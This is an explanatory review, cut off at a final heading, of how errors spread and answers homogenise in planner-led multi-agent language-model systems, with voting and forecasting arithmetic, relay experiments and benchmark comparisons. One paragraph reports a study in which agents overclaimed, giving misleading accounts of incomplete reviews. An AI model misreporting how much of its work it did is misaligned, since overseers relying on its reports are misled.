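# Error propagation and homogenisation in multi-agent language-model systems with a central planner

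## How a planner-led system works and how its errors combine

In a multi-agent language-model system, several language models, or several copies of one model with different instructions, work on the same job and pass text to one another. In many of these systems, one model, the planner, splits the job into parts, gives each part to another model (a specialist), reads the results and writes the answer. Developers also call the planner an orchestrator, manager or lead agent, and call the specialists workers, delegates or subagents.

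Dividing the work lets the system do more at once, but it also makes the specialists depend on the planner for most of their information, so one mistake in its instructions can reach all of them. Copies of one model working from similar instructions may also return similar answers, and their agreement can then be mistaken for independent confirmation.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that interacts with an environment through observation and action, often in pursuit of a specified goal. It defines a language-model agent as a language model plus tools it can call, a memory, and code that turns its text into actions. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) uses the term more broadly,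 for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. The difference matters for errors because an agent with a search tool can bring in evidence from outside the text the agents already share, while a component that only responds to a prompt cannot.

Chance also affects every run, because language models generate text by random sampling. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the same agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next on identical input.

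### One task through the loop

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives traces of a financial task much like analysing a company's prospects for an investor. A single agent searched the web for merger news, then searched the company's regulatory filings, then spent five more turns exploring one thing after another without enough breadth. In the planner-led version, one specialist covered news and regulation, a second covered the filings, and a third covered the effect on operations. The planner then combined their findings.

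The planner decides when to start specialists, which ones to choose, how they should communicate, which tools they may call and how to combine their partial outputs (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, 2026). The mechanism can be very simple. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, it is a few tools that let the model start a specialist, send it input, wait for it, resume it and close it (*Inside the Scaffold*, 2026).

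**Splitting.** The planner first turns the request into subtasks. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents the plan as a graph, with subtasks as nodes and arrows showing which subtasks need the results of others. For the investor, specialists can work on the news and the filings at the same time, but a forecast of next year's earnings has to wait for both. He, Kim and colleagues warn that such plans may depart from what the user meant, miss constraints specific to the field, or contain made-up content. Omissions are probably the worst of these errors. If no subtask covers the debt that falls due next spring, the analysis will be misleading even if every specialist's work is faultless.

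A planner can also split a task unnecessarily. Kim and colleagues describe a Minecraft task, crafting a wall, that a single agent completes in three short turns. The planner-led team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

**Briefing.** Each specialist then gets a brief containing its instructions and whatever context the planner passes along. Reid and colleagues point out that specialists generally cannot see the full task. If the planner confuses the parent company with a subsidiary of the same name, three specialists will research the wrong firm, and none of them will have the investor's original question to check against. This is a common-cause error, a single fault that makes several agents fail together.

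The planner may have little information when it divides the task. In *SAGE* (2026), a system that connects language models to a changing set of software agents, the module that divides the task receives only the names of the agents and their actions, so a badly chosen name is enough to misdirect work.

A specialist agent typically works in a small loop: it reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Reid and colleagues give an invented example in which a forecasting agent handles complex market indicators well but misreads a simple bar chart, taking 10.5 thousand units for 105 thousand. A purchasing agent then orders materials for the larger number, a production agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books the trucks. This is the simplest form of error propagation, in which a mistake at one step causes mistakes at later ones. Reid and colleagues argue that language-model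 agents typically accept such input uncritically, where a person might question it, but their example is only an illustration and isn't evidence for this claim.

**Reporting.** The planner usually sees only the specialist's report, which is shorter than the work behind it. The wording of a report can shift its meaning. In another of Reid and colleagues' invented cases, an agent that manages a power grid reports a substation as "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and an agent that drafts public notices announces that the power is back. A report also may not show how little the specialist read. For the investor, "no litigation risk found" might mean that the specialist read every filing or only two. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared 600 runs in which an agent had to use subagents with 600 in which it could not, across six models and five scenarios.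 Delegation increased how much of the material the agents read, but incomplete reviews remained misleading.

**Aggregation.** The planner can combine the reports by vote, average or written synthesis. In the investor's case it has to write a synthesis, since the specialists answered different questions. That gives the planner much discretion. If the filings show shrinking margins and the news coverage is glowing, the planner can weigh the two, or it can write a smooth summary that leaves out the margins. Kim and colleagues treat the planner's ability to override a specialist as a separate design choice.

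**Checking.** Some systems add a verifier, which may be another agent, a test or a person, to check an output before the system accepts it. *SAGE* has an evaluator that compares each result with the subtask its orchestrator assigned. This can catch a specialist that didn't follow the subtask, but not a mistake in the subtask itself, because the evaluator uses the subtask as its standard. An evaluator that also received the investor's original request, or looked up the company's registration number itself, would be more likely to catch such a mistake.

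After the check, the planner can either stop or revise the plan and delegate again. Weber distinguishes planner-executor systems, which use feedback to replan, from orchestrator-worker systems, which only plan and delegate. Anthropic calls its Research feature an orchestrator-worker system, but it is close to a planner-executor system in Weber's classification because a lead agent decides whether its subagents need to investigate further. Another round can repair an error, but the error can also affect the new work. Because the planner decides whether to continue, *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes the orchestrator as a critical single point of failure.

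### Four other ways to arrange the work

Kim and colleagues set the planner-led design, which they call centralised, beside four alternatives. The five differ in who exchanges text with whom.

| Design | Who exchanges text | How the answer comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody; one model works from one running history | The agent writes it |
| Independent agents | Each agent sends its output to a collector, never to the others | The collector joins the outputs |
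| Planner-led (centralised) | The planner and each specialist | The planner synthesises, over one or more rounds |
| Peer discussion (decentralised) | Every agent with every other | The agents debate until they reach a consensus |
| Hybrid | The planner with each specialist, plus some links between specialists | The planner synthesises after limited discussion among peers |

A single agent loses no information between steps because each step has access to the whole history. It may review its own work, but Kim and colleagues do not count that as collaboration because the same decision-maker does both the work and the review.

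Kim and colleagues use "independent" for a system in which the collector joins the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the result. Elsewhere the word often describes agents that answer the same question separately and then vote, so correct answers can outnumber a mistaken one. We can therefore infer little about voting systems from results for systems that only join outputs.

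In peer discussion, agents can correct one another but can also mislead one another. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) adds that systems without a controller are harder to audit, whereas a hierarchy localises responsibility. The hybrid keeps the hierarchy but lets specialists share findings, so the agent reading the filings might notice that the agent reading the news has the wrong company. These extra links can also spread false statements. No design is best for every task. Kim and colleagues measured large gains over a single agent on some tasks and large losses on others.

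Weber writes that centrally controlled systems dominated in practice in 2025, but the claim rests on Weber's own automated analysis of published case studies from one software platform. In *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026), Su, Esposito and colleagues reviewed 138 talks by practitioners and found that many systems rely on a coordinating agent, but they don't give a share. Commercial figures are less informative. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) repeats Databricks' report of a 327% rise in multi-agent workflows among its customers over four months. Databricks, a data-software company, had just introduced features for building such workflows. Only 19% of the organisations had deployed agents at scale.

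Models that have a tool for starting subagents do not always use it. On questions about large codebases, *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that two Claude models started at least one subagent in 96% and 99% of trials, while two Gemini models with a comparable tool did so in about 1% or fewer. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) also reports that whether a main agent delegates depends on the model. The design is widespread, but there seems to be no reliable figure for its share of real use.

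### Steps that must all succeed

Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. If no later step can repair an earlier failure, the task succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Ten specialists working at the same time have the same 60% chance of producing a correct answer if it needs every one of their results. This is usually the case in a planner-led system, where the specialists cover different parts and none serves as a backup for another. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that coding agents generally start more subagents on harder tasks, so as tasks get harder, more parts may well have to be correct while each becomes less likely to be.

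The result depends heavily on the assumption about repair. If a check catches and fixes half the failures at each step, the failure rate per step falls to 2.5% and overall success rises to about 78%. The result also depends on whether the steps fail independently. If the ten steps always failed together, the whole task would succeed 95% of the time, because the failures would fall in the same few runs. Shared failure therefore helps when every part has to work, but it does harm when the parts are supposed to back each other up.

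### Votes, and the error that a vote cannot remove

Now let five agents answer the same yes-or-no question, say whether the company will meet its debt payments next year. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10(0.8³ × 0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴ × 0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

As more independent agents vote, the chance that the majority is correct approaches 100%, provided each agent is right more often than not. This is Condorcet's jury theorem. If five independent agents are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is correct about 32% of the time, which is less often than a single agent.

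Suppose next that the planner writes a wrong brief in 10% of tasks, causing all five agents to fail, and that the majority is still right in 94% of the other tasks. The majority is then right in 0.9 × 0.94, or about 85%, of all tasks, and adding more agents cannot raise this above 90%.

The comparison is slightly unfair, since the wrong briefs also lower each agent's own accuracy, from 80% to 72%. Independent agents at 72% make the fairer benchmark:

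| | 5 agents | 15 agents | Limit as agents increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 80% of the time | 94% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Independent, each right 72% of the time | 86% | 97% | 100% |
| Right 80% of the time, but all fail together in 10% of tasks | 85% | 90% | 90% |

With five agents, the common cause lowers accuracy only slightly more than ordinary unreliability would. With fifteen, the difference is about seven percentage points, and the common cause accounts for nearly all the remaining error. Someone who tested the agents one at a time would measure 72% accuracy with either kind of error and could not tell which system would improve with more agents.

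### Averages and forecasts

Estimates of a quantity call for different arithmetic. Let *n* agents each estimate next year's revenue, with errors that have mean zero and equal variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

An average of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting this equal to the variance of the average of *n* estimates with pairwise correlation *r* gives the effective number of agents, *m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). At *r* = 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones and a hundred to 1.98. As *n* grows, *m* approaches a limit of 1/*r*, which is 2 in this case. At *r* = 0.1, ten agents are equivalent to about 5.3 independent ones, so lowering the correlation can reduce the variance far more than adding agents.

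The formula applies to simple averages, not to votes, and it leaves out bias. If the brief omits a lost contract and this makes every estimate 3% too high, the average will also be 3% too high, however large the team and however low the correlation between the remaining errors.

When agents give probabilities, researchers commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Studies average the score over many questions because a single score reveals very little. If the true chance is *p*, the expected score of a forecast *f* is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *f* = *p*, so forecasters have an incentive to report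 the probability they believe.

For any one question, the Brier score of the average forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts around their mean. If two agents forecast 60% and 80% for an event that happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The combined forecast of 70% scores 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts. If both agents had answered 70%, averaging would have gained nothing. More spread does not by itself improve the combined forecast, because pushing forecasts apart at random makes the individual scores worse, which can easily outweigh the gain from averaging.

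### Agreement and what it is worth

Homogenisation means a fall in the variety of answers. It can happen within a team, when the specialists on one task return the same thing, or across runs and users, when a system gives thousands of investors much the same analysis. Either can occur without the other, so each has to be measured separately. For example, three specialists may disagree sharply while the planner's synthesis is always the same cautious "hold". Or the specialists may echo their brief in every run while the brief varies between runs, so that different investors get different answers.

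Reid and colleagues distinguish two reasons why agents in a team may make the same error. The first is monoculture collapse, in which agents built on the same or similar models fail on the same inputs, even without communicating. The second is conformity bias, in which agents communicate and reinforce a claim that one of them has made. A shared brief is a further cause, and could lead even quite different models that never communicate to make the same error. Recording each agent's answer before any discussion helps to distinguish conformity bias from the other two causes.

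Agents may agree because they are all correct. If the annual report states last year's revenue, every specialist that looks it up should return the same number, and any difference would mean that some of them got it wrong. But when answers have shared causes, agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct. In the earlier example, five agents answered a yes-or-no question. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and each agent is right 80% of the time, a unanimous answer from independent agents has a posterior probability (the probability given the evidence) of about 99.9%. If the agents are in effect one agent copied five times, it is 80%.

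A wrong brief can make a unanimous verdict less reliable than a split one. If the brief is wrong in 10% of tasks, as before, and a wrong brief makes all five agents give the same wrong answer, a unanimous verdict is right only about 75% of the time. A four-to-one verdict is right about 98% of the time, because the agents can disagree only when the brief is right. Real shared faults will seldom mislead every agent in the same way, and a weaker fault would narrow the gap.

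## What is lost when a question is relayed between agents

A team of agents can lose accuracy even when none of them makes a mistake, because a message usually contains less information than its sender had. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) use decision theory to prove that a team without new evidence cannot outperform an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information. They also derive a formula for the loss caused by relaying information in a message. Their experiments with language models produced very large losses, but the set-up was much harsher than a typical planner-led system.

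### The limit on delegation

Suppose one folder holds all the available evidence on whether a company will meet its debt payments next year. An ideal decision-maker reads it, works out the correct probability of each outcome and picks the answer with the lowest expected loss. Could a planner and five specialists do better with the same folder?

The planner writes its briefs from the folder, the specialists write their reports from the briefs and the folder, and the planner writes the answer from the reports. Random sampling affects each of these texts but is unrelated to whether the company will pay. For any given folder, the team's answer is therefore either fixed or drawn at random from several answers. The ideal decision-maker could give any of those answers and chooses the best one for that folder. A random draw cannot do better on average than the best answer, so the team can at best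 match the ideal decision-maker.

The proof applies to any number of agents, as long as messages only move forward through the network. A planner that delegates over several rounds meets this condition, since each round is a new step. If a specialist runs a search, the result counts as new evidence (an "exogenous signal" in the paper's terms), and the system is then compared with an ideal decision-maker who has both the folder and the search result. A checking agent that only rereads the folder adds no new evidence.

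### What a message costs

The formula follows from the expected Brier score of a forecast *f*, (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* now stands for the probability given the full evidence. An agent with that evidence can forecast *p* itself, which leaves only the second term. An agent with only a message cannot tell which of several bodies of evidence lies behind it, so its best forecast is *q*, the average of *p* over all the evidence that would have produced that message. Its expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is worse by (*q* − *p*)². The average loss is therefore the mean squared difference between the posterior given the full evidence and the posterior given only the message.

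For example, suppose the folder can be in one of four equally likely states, in which the company will pay with probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. A specialist reads the folder and reports only "likely" or "unlikely".

| Probability given the folder | Message | Probability given the message | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | likely | 0.75 | 0.0225 |
| 0.6 | likely | 0.75 | 0.0225 |
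| 0.4 | unlikely | 0.25 | 0.0225 |
| 0.1 | unlikely | 0.25 | 0.0225 |

The average squared gap is 0.0225. Ao and colleagues use a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors on "yes" and on "no", which doubles this figure to 0.045. On that scale, the best achievable expected score worsens from 0.33 with the folder to 0.375 with the message.

Another message of the same length could be worthless. If the specialist reported only whether the evidence was strong (0.9 or 0.1) or weak (0.6 or 0.4), but not which way it pointed, the planner's estimate would be 0.5 in both cases. The loss would be 0.17, the same as if the specialist had sent nothing.

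How much the loss matters also depends on the decision. Someone who only has to guess yes or no will be right 75% of the time with either the folder or the original message. But an investor who buys the company's bonds only when the probability of payment exceeds 80% needs to know whether "likely" stood for 0.9 or 0.6.

Ao and colleagues extend the result to chains of agents using log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Losses from successive hand-offs add up, and later agents cannot recover information an earlier one dropped unless they have access to the evidence. A hand-off that preserves the posterior adds no loss, so a long chain of such hand-offs may do better than a single one that drops information. The number of agents or rounds is therefore a poor predictor of a system's reliability.

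### The relay experiment

To see how this works with language models, Ao and colleagues took 200 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each. A single agent saw the question and had instructions to think step by step. In the relays, the first agent saw the question and wrote two or three paragraphs on what it asked and which fields of knowledge were relevant, with instructions not to answer it. In the three-agent relay, the second agent received only this analysis and reasoned through the choices, and the third received only the second agent's text and picked a letter. These were the results with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini:

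| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent | 90.7% |
| Prose relay, two agents | 41.2% |
| Prose relay, three agents | 43.5% |
| Prose relay, five agents | 22.5% |
| One agent with Wikipedia search | 87.2% |
| Two specialists, one with Wikipedia and one with an academic search engine, and an aggregator | 89.8% |
| Two specialists, both with Wikipedia, and an aggregator | 89.8% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the five-agent relay did essentially no better than chance. Accuracy fell unevenly, dropping nearly 50 points at the first hand-off, when the question was no longer passed on. The three-agent relay did slightly better than the two-agent one. If the first agent's analysis did not copy out the four options, even a perfect reasoner later in the chain could not know which letter stood for which answer.

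On a subset of 50 questions, Ao and colleagues compared a relay that passed along prose with one that passed along four probabilities, one for each option. With three stages, the probability relay scored 75.2% and the prose relay 58.1%. (The prose relay scored 43.5% on the full set, which is not comparable with the 75.2%.) They attribute the difference to the format. However, the first agent in the probability relay had to estimate the answer, while the first agent in the prose relay was told not to give one. The 17-point difference therefore partly reflects whether an agent that had seen the question tried to answer it. A fairer test would let the first agent in the prose relay give its answer and its reasons.

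For each question, Ao and colleagues also measured how far the relay shifted the model's probabilities for the four options and compared this with the loss of accuracy. The correlation was 0.72 for three agents and 0.44 for five. These correlations are weaker evidence for the formula than they might seem, because when a model starts out right about 90% of the time, a large shift in its probabilities will usually be away from the correct answer.

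In a separate test of new evidence, which involved no delegation, Ao and colleagues asked a single agent about 200 invented entities with made-up attributes. It scored 24.3% without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one. A large gain was almost guaranteed, since no model could have learned these facts in training. The 17% it still got wrong with the tool may be more interesting, because the tool could supply every answer and an ideal decision-maker would have made no errors.

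On MMLU, by contrast, the model already answered most questions correctly without Wikipedia, and adding it did not raise the score above the single agent's 90.7%. It is unclear whether the search did any harm, because the Wikipedia agent's prompt called for only an answer letter and omitted the instruction to think step by step. Ao and colleagues also report a 3.8-point gain from the same tool elsewhere.

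### From the relay to real systems

A planner-led system is rarely a relay of this kind. The planner still has the user's question when the reports come back, so the question itself is not lost. Information can still be lost in the brief and in the report, but there is no reason to expect a loss of 50 points. The experiment also gave delegation little chance to help, because the questions were short and one agent could already answer nine out of ten.

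The more basic difficulty is that a language model is not an ideal decision-maker. In a later version of the paper, Ao and colleagues split a planner's error rate into the lowest rate its information allows and the extra error from using that information badly. Once the reports are in, only further evidence can reduce the first part, but another look or more computation may reduce the second. The theorem therefore does not rule out three models doing better than one with the same folder. If a single model tends to overlook details in a 300-page folder, three models with 100 pages each may overlook fewer, and this could outweigh what their reports leave out.

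*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) tests these two sources of error separately, using artificial tasks for which the correct probabilities can be calculated. In one example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type was delivered. If the two types are equally likely and the delivery is independent of the order, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. Together, the two reports give no information about whether the connectors match, whereas exchanging the connector types would give the answer.

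In a version of this task that included capacities and temperatures as well as connectors, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases with each of the three models tested, while passing on the underlying specifications gave the right answer in all 60. In Ao and colleagues' relay, by contrast, passing probabilities was the better method.

How much is lost depends on whether the pieces of evidence matter separately or only in combination. When three agents each had an independent reading from a sensor, Chu and Shen could recover the exact joint probability from the agents' separate probabilities. The investor's specialists, however, often hold evidence that matters only in combination. One might find that a large loan falls due in March, and another that the company's credit line expires in February. Each could reasonably report that default is unlikely, and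 a planner that received only those two conclusions would miss that the facts together are alarming.

Chu and Shen also tested whether the theoretical loss predicts the loss in actual models. They varied how much information probability reports discard across nine settings of another task. For the larger of their two Qwen models, with 27 billion parameters, the observed penalty was always within 0.020 of the prediction in log loss. For comparison, assigning 50% to each answer of an even yes-or-no question gives a log loss of 0.69. The smaller Qwen model deviated more because it made more mistakes. This is better evidence for the theory than the MMLU relay, though it comes from small models and synthetic tasks.

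What a specialist should report depends on what the planner needs to know. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent held an error code and another held a manual of 16 or 64 entries. With a limit of 64 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the Qwen models answered 74 of 100 cases correctly when the manual holder sent entries without knowing the code, and all 100 when it received the code first. A compressed version of the whole manual did equally well on the cases they sampled. Google's Gemma model left out the code in 32 of 50 cases and then gained nothing from asking first.

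Even when an agent receives everything, it can misread it. When Chu and Shen sent a compressed manual of 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model received all of it but read it correctly in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when they allowed it more reasoning.

Planners can also go back and ask, which the MMLU relay did not allow. The later version of Ao and colleagues' paper considers a service centre that can handle eleven of twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the last. A specialist that can report only one yes-or-no fact can say whether a particular provider is free or whether any provider is. The first report sometimes lets the planner complete the plan at once. The second never identifies a provider, but a "yes" means that opening this specialist's record will solve the problem. Ao and colleagues prove that choosing reports to maximise immediate success can lead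 to far more follow-up work. They also show that identical specialists may do best by reporting different kinds of facts.

### Anthropic's case and Cognition's case

In June 2025, two companies that build agents published apparently opposite advice within a day of each other. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) argues for a planner. The Research feature, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents searching in parallel, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. Anthropic did not publish the underlying scores.

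Anthropic illustrates the gain from delegation with a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent searched one company after another and failed, while a team of agents divided up the companies and succeeded. This is close to the best case for delegation, because each company's board can be looked up without knowing about the others, and a list of names loses almost nothing when a subagent reports it.

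Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. It concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about fifteen times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. If token use explains most of the performance, a good part of the 90.2% gain might have come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work.

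In early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system, the lead agent sometimes gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In that case, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

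*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argues against dividing work among agents. Yan imagines a planner that splits the job of copying the game Flappy Bird between subagents. One misreads its part and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine the two. Yan argues that giving both subagents the original request would help only a little, because in practice the planner has also had a long conversation with the user and consulted tools before splitting the job. He therefore recommends sharing the full history of what each agent has done, not just individual messages.

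Under the communication formula, passing on the full history loses no information, at least for a reader who can use all of it. Yan's second objection is that every action involves unstated decisions, about visual style for example, and two agents working at the same time may decide differently even if both have read everything. According to jxnl.co (2025), a report on a later session with Yan, parallel coding agents may also write duplicate code or make incompatible choices about how parts of a program connect. More complete briefs can reduce such conflicts, but a planner would have to anticipate every decision to rule them out.

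Yan's default is a single agent that works through the task in one continuous history. For longer tasks, he suggests a separate model that compresses the history into its key decisions and events, though he admits this is hard to get right. The compressed history carries information from the agent's earlier work to its later work, and it can lose some of that information just as a specialist's report can. So a single agent avoids communication loss only while the task fits in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

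The two companies disagree less than the titles suggest. Anthropic writes that tasks with many dependencies between agents are a poor fit for multi-agent systems, and it includes most coding among them. Yan accepts subagents that only answer a well-defined question. Each position also suits the product its company was selling, a research tool in Anthropic's case and a coding agent in Yan's. Yan offers examples and experience but no measurements.

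Cognition has since moved closer to Anthropic. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that a narrower class of systems now works in practice, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. Cognition also sells a system in which one Devin plans a large task and splits it among other Devins. The old problems still needed dedicated work. The managing agent tended to write overly detailed instructions about code it had little context on, and wrote as if the other agents had the same context it did.

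Yan found that Cognition's review agent works best when it starts without the coding agent's history, which seems to contradict his earlier advice to share everything. More information could never make an ideal decision-maker worse off, because it could ignore whatever was irrelevant. But Yan argues that real models make poorer decisions as their context grows, so a reviewer with less to read notices more. He gives no figures for the same reviewer with the full history, but his explanation is plausible, and the delegation limit does not rule out such a gain.

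Anthropic still seems to recommend multi-agent systems only in some cases. According to a summary on the blog gu-log, a later guide from the company recommends them when irrelevant material is filling up an agent's context, when work can proceed in parallel, and when a task calls for specialisation. Yan also mentions an Anthropic beta feature that lets a smaller model consult a larger one, which is closer to asking for advice than to handing over the work.

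Academic work has raised a more general doubt about multi-agent systems. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strong single-agent baseline. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found that simpler single agents with the same tools and retrieved material often match or beat multi-agent systems at much lower cost. This is roughly what the delegation limit predicts if a single model uses its evidence well. It does not directly contradict Anthropic's result, because Anthropic's team of agents was free to retrieve more material than its single agent did.

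### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose a single agent makes ten searches for the investor, while a planner-led team has three specialists that make ten searches each. If the team writes the better analysis, the reason may be the planner or the twenty extra searches. Ao and colleagues argue that a clean comparison must give both designs the same outside evidence and the same capacity for the message that reaches the agent writing the answer. Otherwise, they argue, many of the reported gains from multi-agent systems should count as gains from access to information.

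There are two ways to give the single agent and the specialists equal evidence. Letting the single agent run thirty searches of its own tests whether dividing up the work helps when access is the same. Giving it the thirty results that the specialists found tests only whether briefs and reports lose information. The second test is closer to the theory, but it would hide one of the main benefits a planner might bring, since specialists who start in different places may find better evidence with the same number of searches.

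Comparisons between a team and a single agent should also give both the same computing budget, because a result obtained with unequal budgets does not show that coordination produced the improvement. If the team uses four times as many tokens as a single agent usually does, the single agent should get four times its usual allowance, which it could use for longer reasoning or, where the answers allow it, for several attempts and a vote. Sometimes a single agent cannot use the extra tokens because its context window is full, and then the team's ability to use more is a real advantage of its design, as Anthropic claims. A customer may also reasonably prefer an expensive system that gives better answers.

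Nechepurenko and Shuvalov knew of no published multi-agent study that met Ao and colleagues' requirement, and tried to run one. They compared five designs on 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using the same model, tools, prompt template and limit on response length, with web search turned off. They let total computation vary between designs and reported how much each used, so the experiment controls information better than computation. No difference between any two designs remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

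A planner-led team can outperform a single agent even when both have the same budget. Fortune (2025) reports that in the budget-matched comparison by Kim and colleagues, a planner-led team did 80% better than a single agent on financial analysis.

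## Five ways of organising agents compared on the same tasks

The 80% gain on financial analysis comes from a much larger comparison, in which Kim and colleagues tested the five designs described earlier (a single agent, independent agents, a planner-led team, peer discussion and a hybrid) on six benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Compared with a single agent, the planner-led team did far better on one benchmark, about the same on three and worse on two. The paper's figures of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for planner-led teams are estimates of extra work, though people often misquote them as the number of times each design amplifies errors. In the same experiments, planner-led teams failed about as often as single agents on average.

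### Results by task

The main experiment used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all dating from 2025 or earlier and ranging from small ones such as GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks ran, which left 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Every design had the same tools and task prompts. In the planner-led team, a planner directed three specialists, who could work for up to five rounds.

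| Benchmark | Single agent | Planner-led team | Relative change | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for an entry-level analyst) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | Planner-led |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information across websites) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% | Peer discussion (+9.2%) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% | Peer discussion (+5.6%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported software bugs) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% | Single agent |
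| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% | Independent (+1.7%) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% | Single agent |

The finance and crafting results show large differences, on 50 and 100 tasks per model respectively. The Terminal-Bench result is much less certain because each model attempted only 20 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for one model and design is typically about 20 percentage points either way. Across the nine models with listed results, the single agent succeeded in 62 of 180 attempts and the planner-led team in 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for seven of the 12 fewer successes, having dropped from nine solved tasks to two.

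Kim and colleagues report that they matched the designs' reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt, but the match seems loose. According to the appendix, a single agent could take at most ten steps, while three specialists could take 45, with three steps each in each of five rounds. In practice, the planner-led team averaged 27.7 turns and the single agent 7.2. They also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the planner-led team. Since the two had nearly equal average success rates, the team must have used about three times as many tokens by this count.

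Yang and Shi (2026) later tested the same conclusions in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*. They note that the earlier paper describes no token limit enforced during each attempt, so some of the gain on financial analysis may come from doing more work, as with Anthropic's research system.

### Why splitting helped with finance and harmed crafting

The finance questions typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. In the trace described earlier, the single agent had to search one source after another, while the specialists could work at the same time because none needed another's findings to begin.

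The planner may account for only part of the gain, since teams without one achieved most of it. Independent agents, whose outputs a collector joined together, did 57% better than the single agent, which implies a success rate of about 55%. Peer discussion reached 60.9%, two percentage points below the planner-led team. The benchmark scores answers against an expert's list of required points, so the joined answers may have scored well partly because they contained more material.

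In the Minecraft trace, the specialists assigned to the recipe and the inventory could add almost nothing, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The agent doing the crafting still had to carry out its steps in order.

Kim and colleagues argue that messages between agents used up tokens the agents needed to keep track of the task. This can explain only part of the loss, because the independent agents exchanged no messages and did worst, completing 17.0% of the crafting tasks. Dividing a fixed allowance of steps among three agents may be the bigger problem. If one agent has to do a whole job, giving it a third of the steps makes it more likely to run out before it finishes.

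The broader explanation is that splitting a task works when the parts can proceed separately and fails when each step depends on the last. The two traces and Anthropic's advice against using multi-agent systems for tasks with many dependencies fit this explanation. But Kim and colleagues did not vary dependence while holding the rest of the task fixed. They gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1, based partly on how strictly its steps depend on one another, but finance and crafting scored nearly the same (0.407 and 0.419). The score also reflects how much multi-agent designs lost on each benchmark, so it cannot independently explain those losses.

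### What "17.2 times" measures

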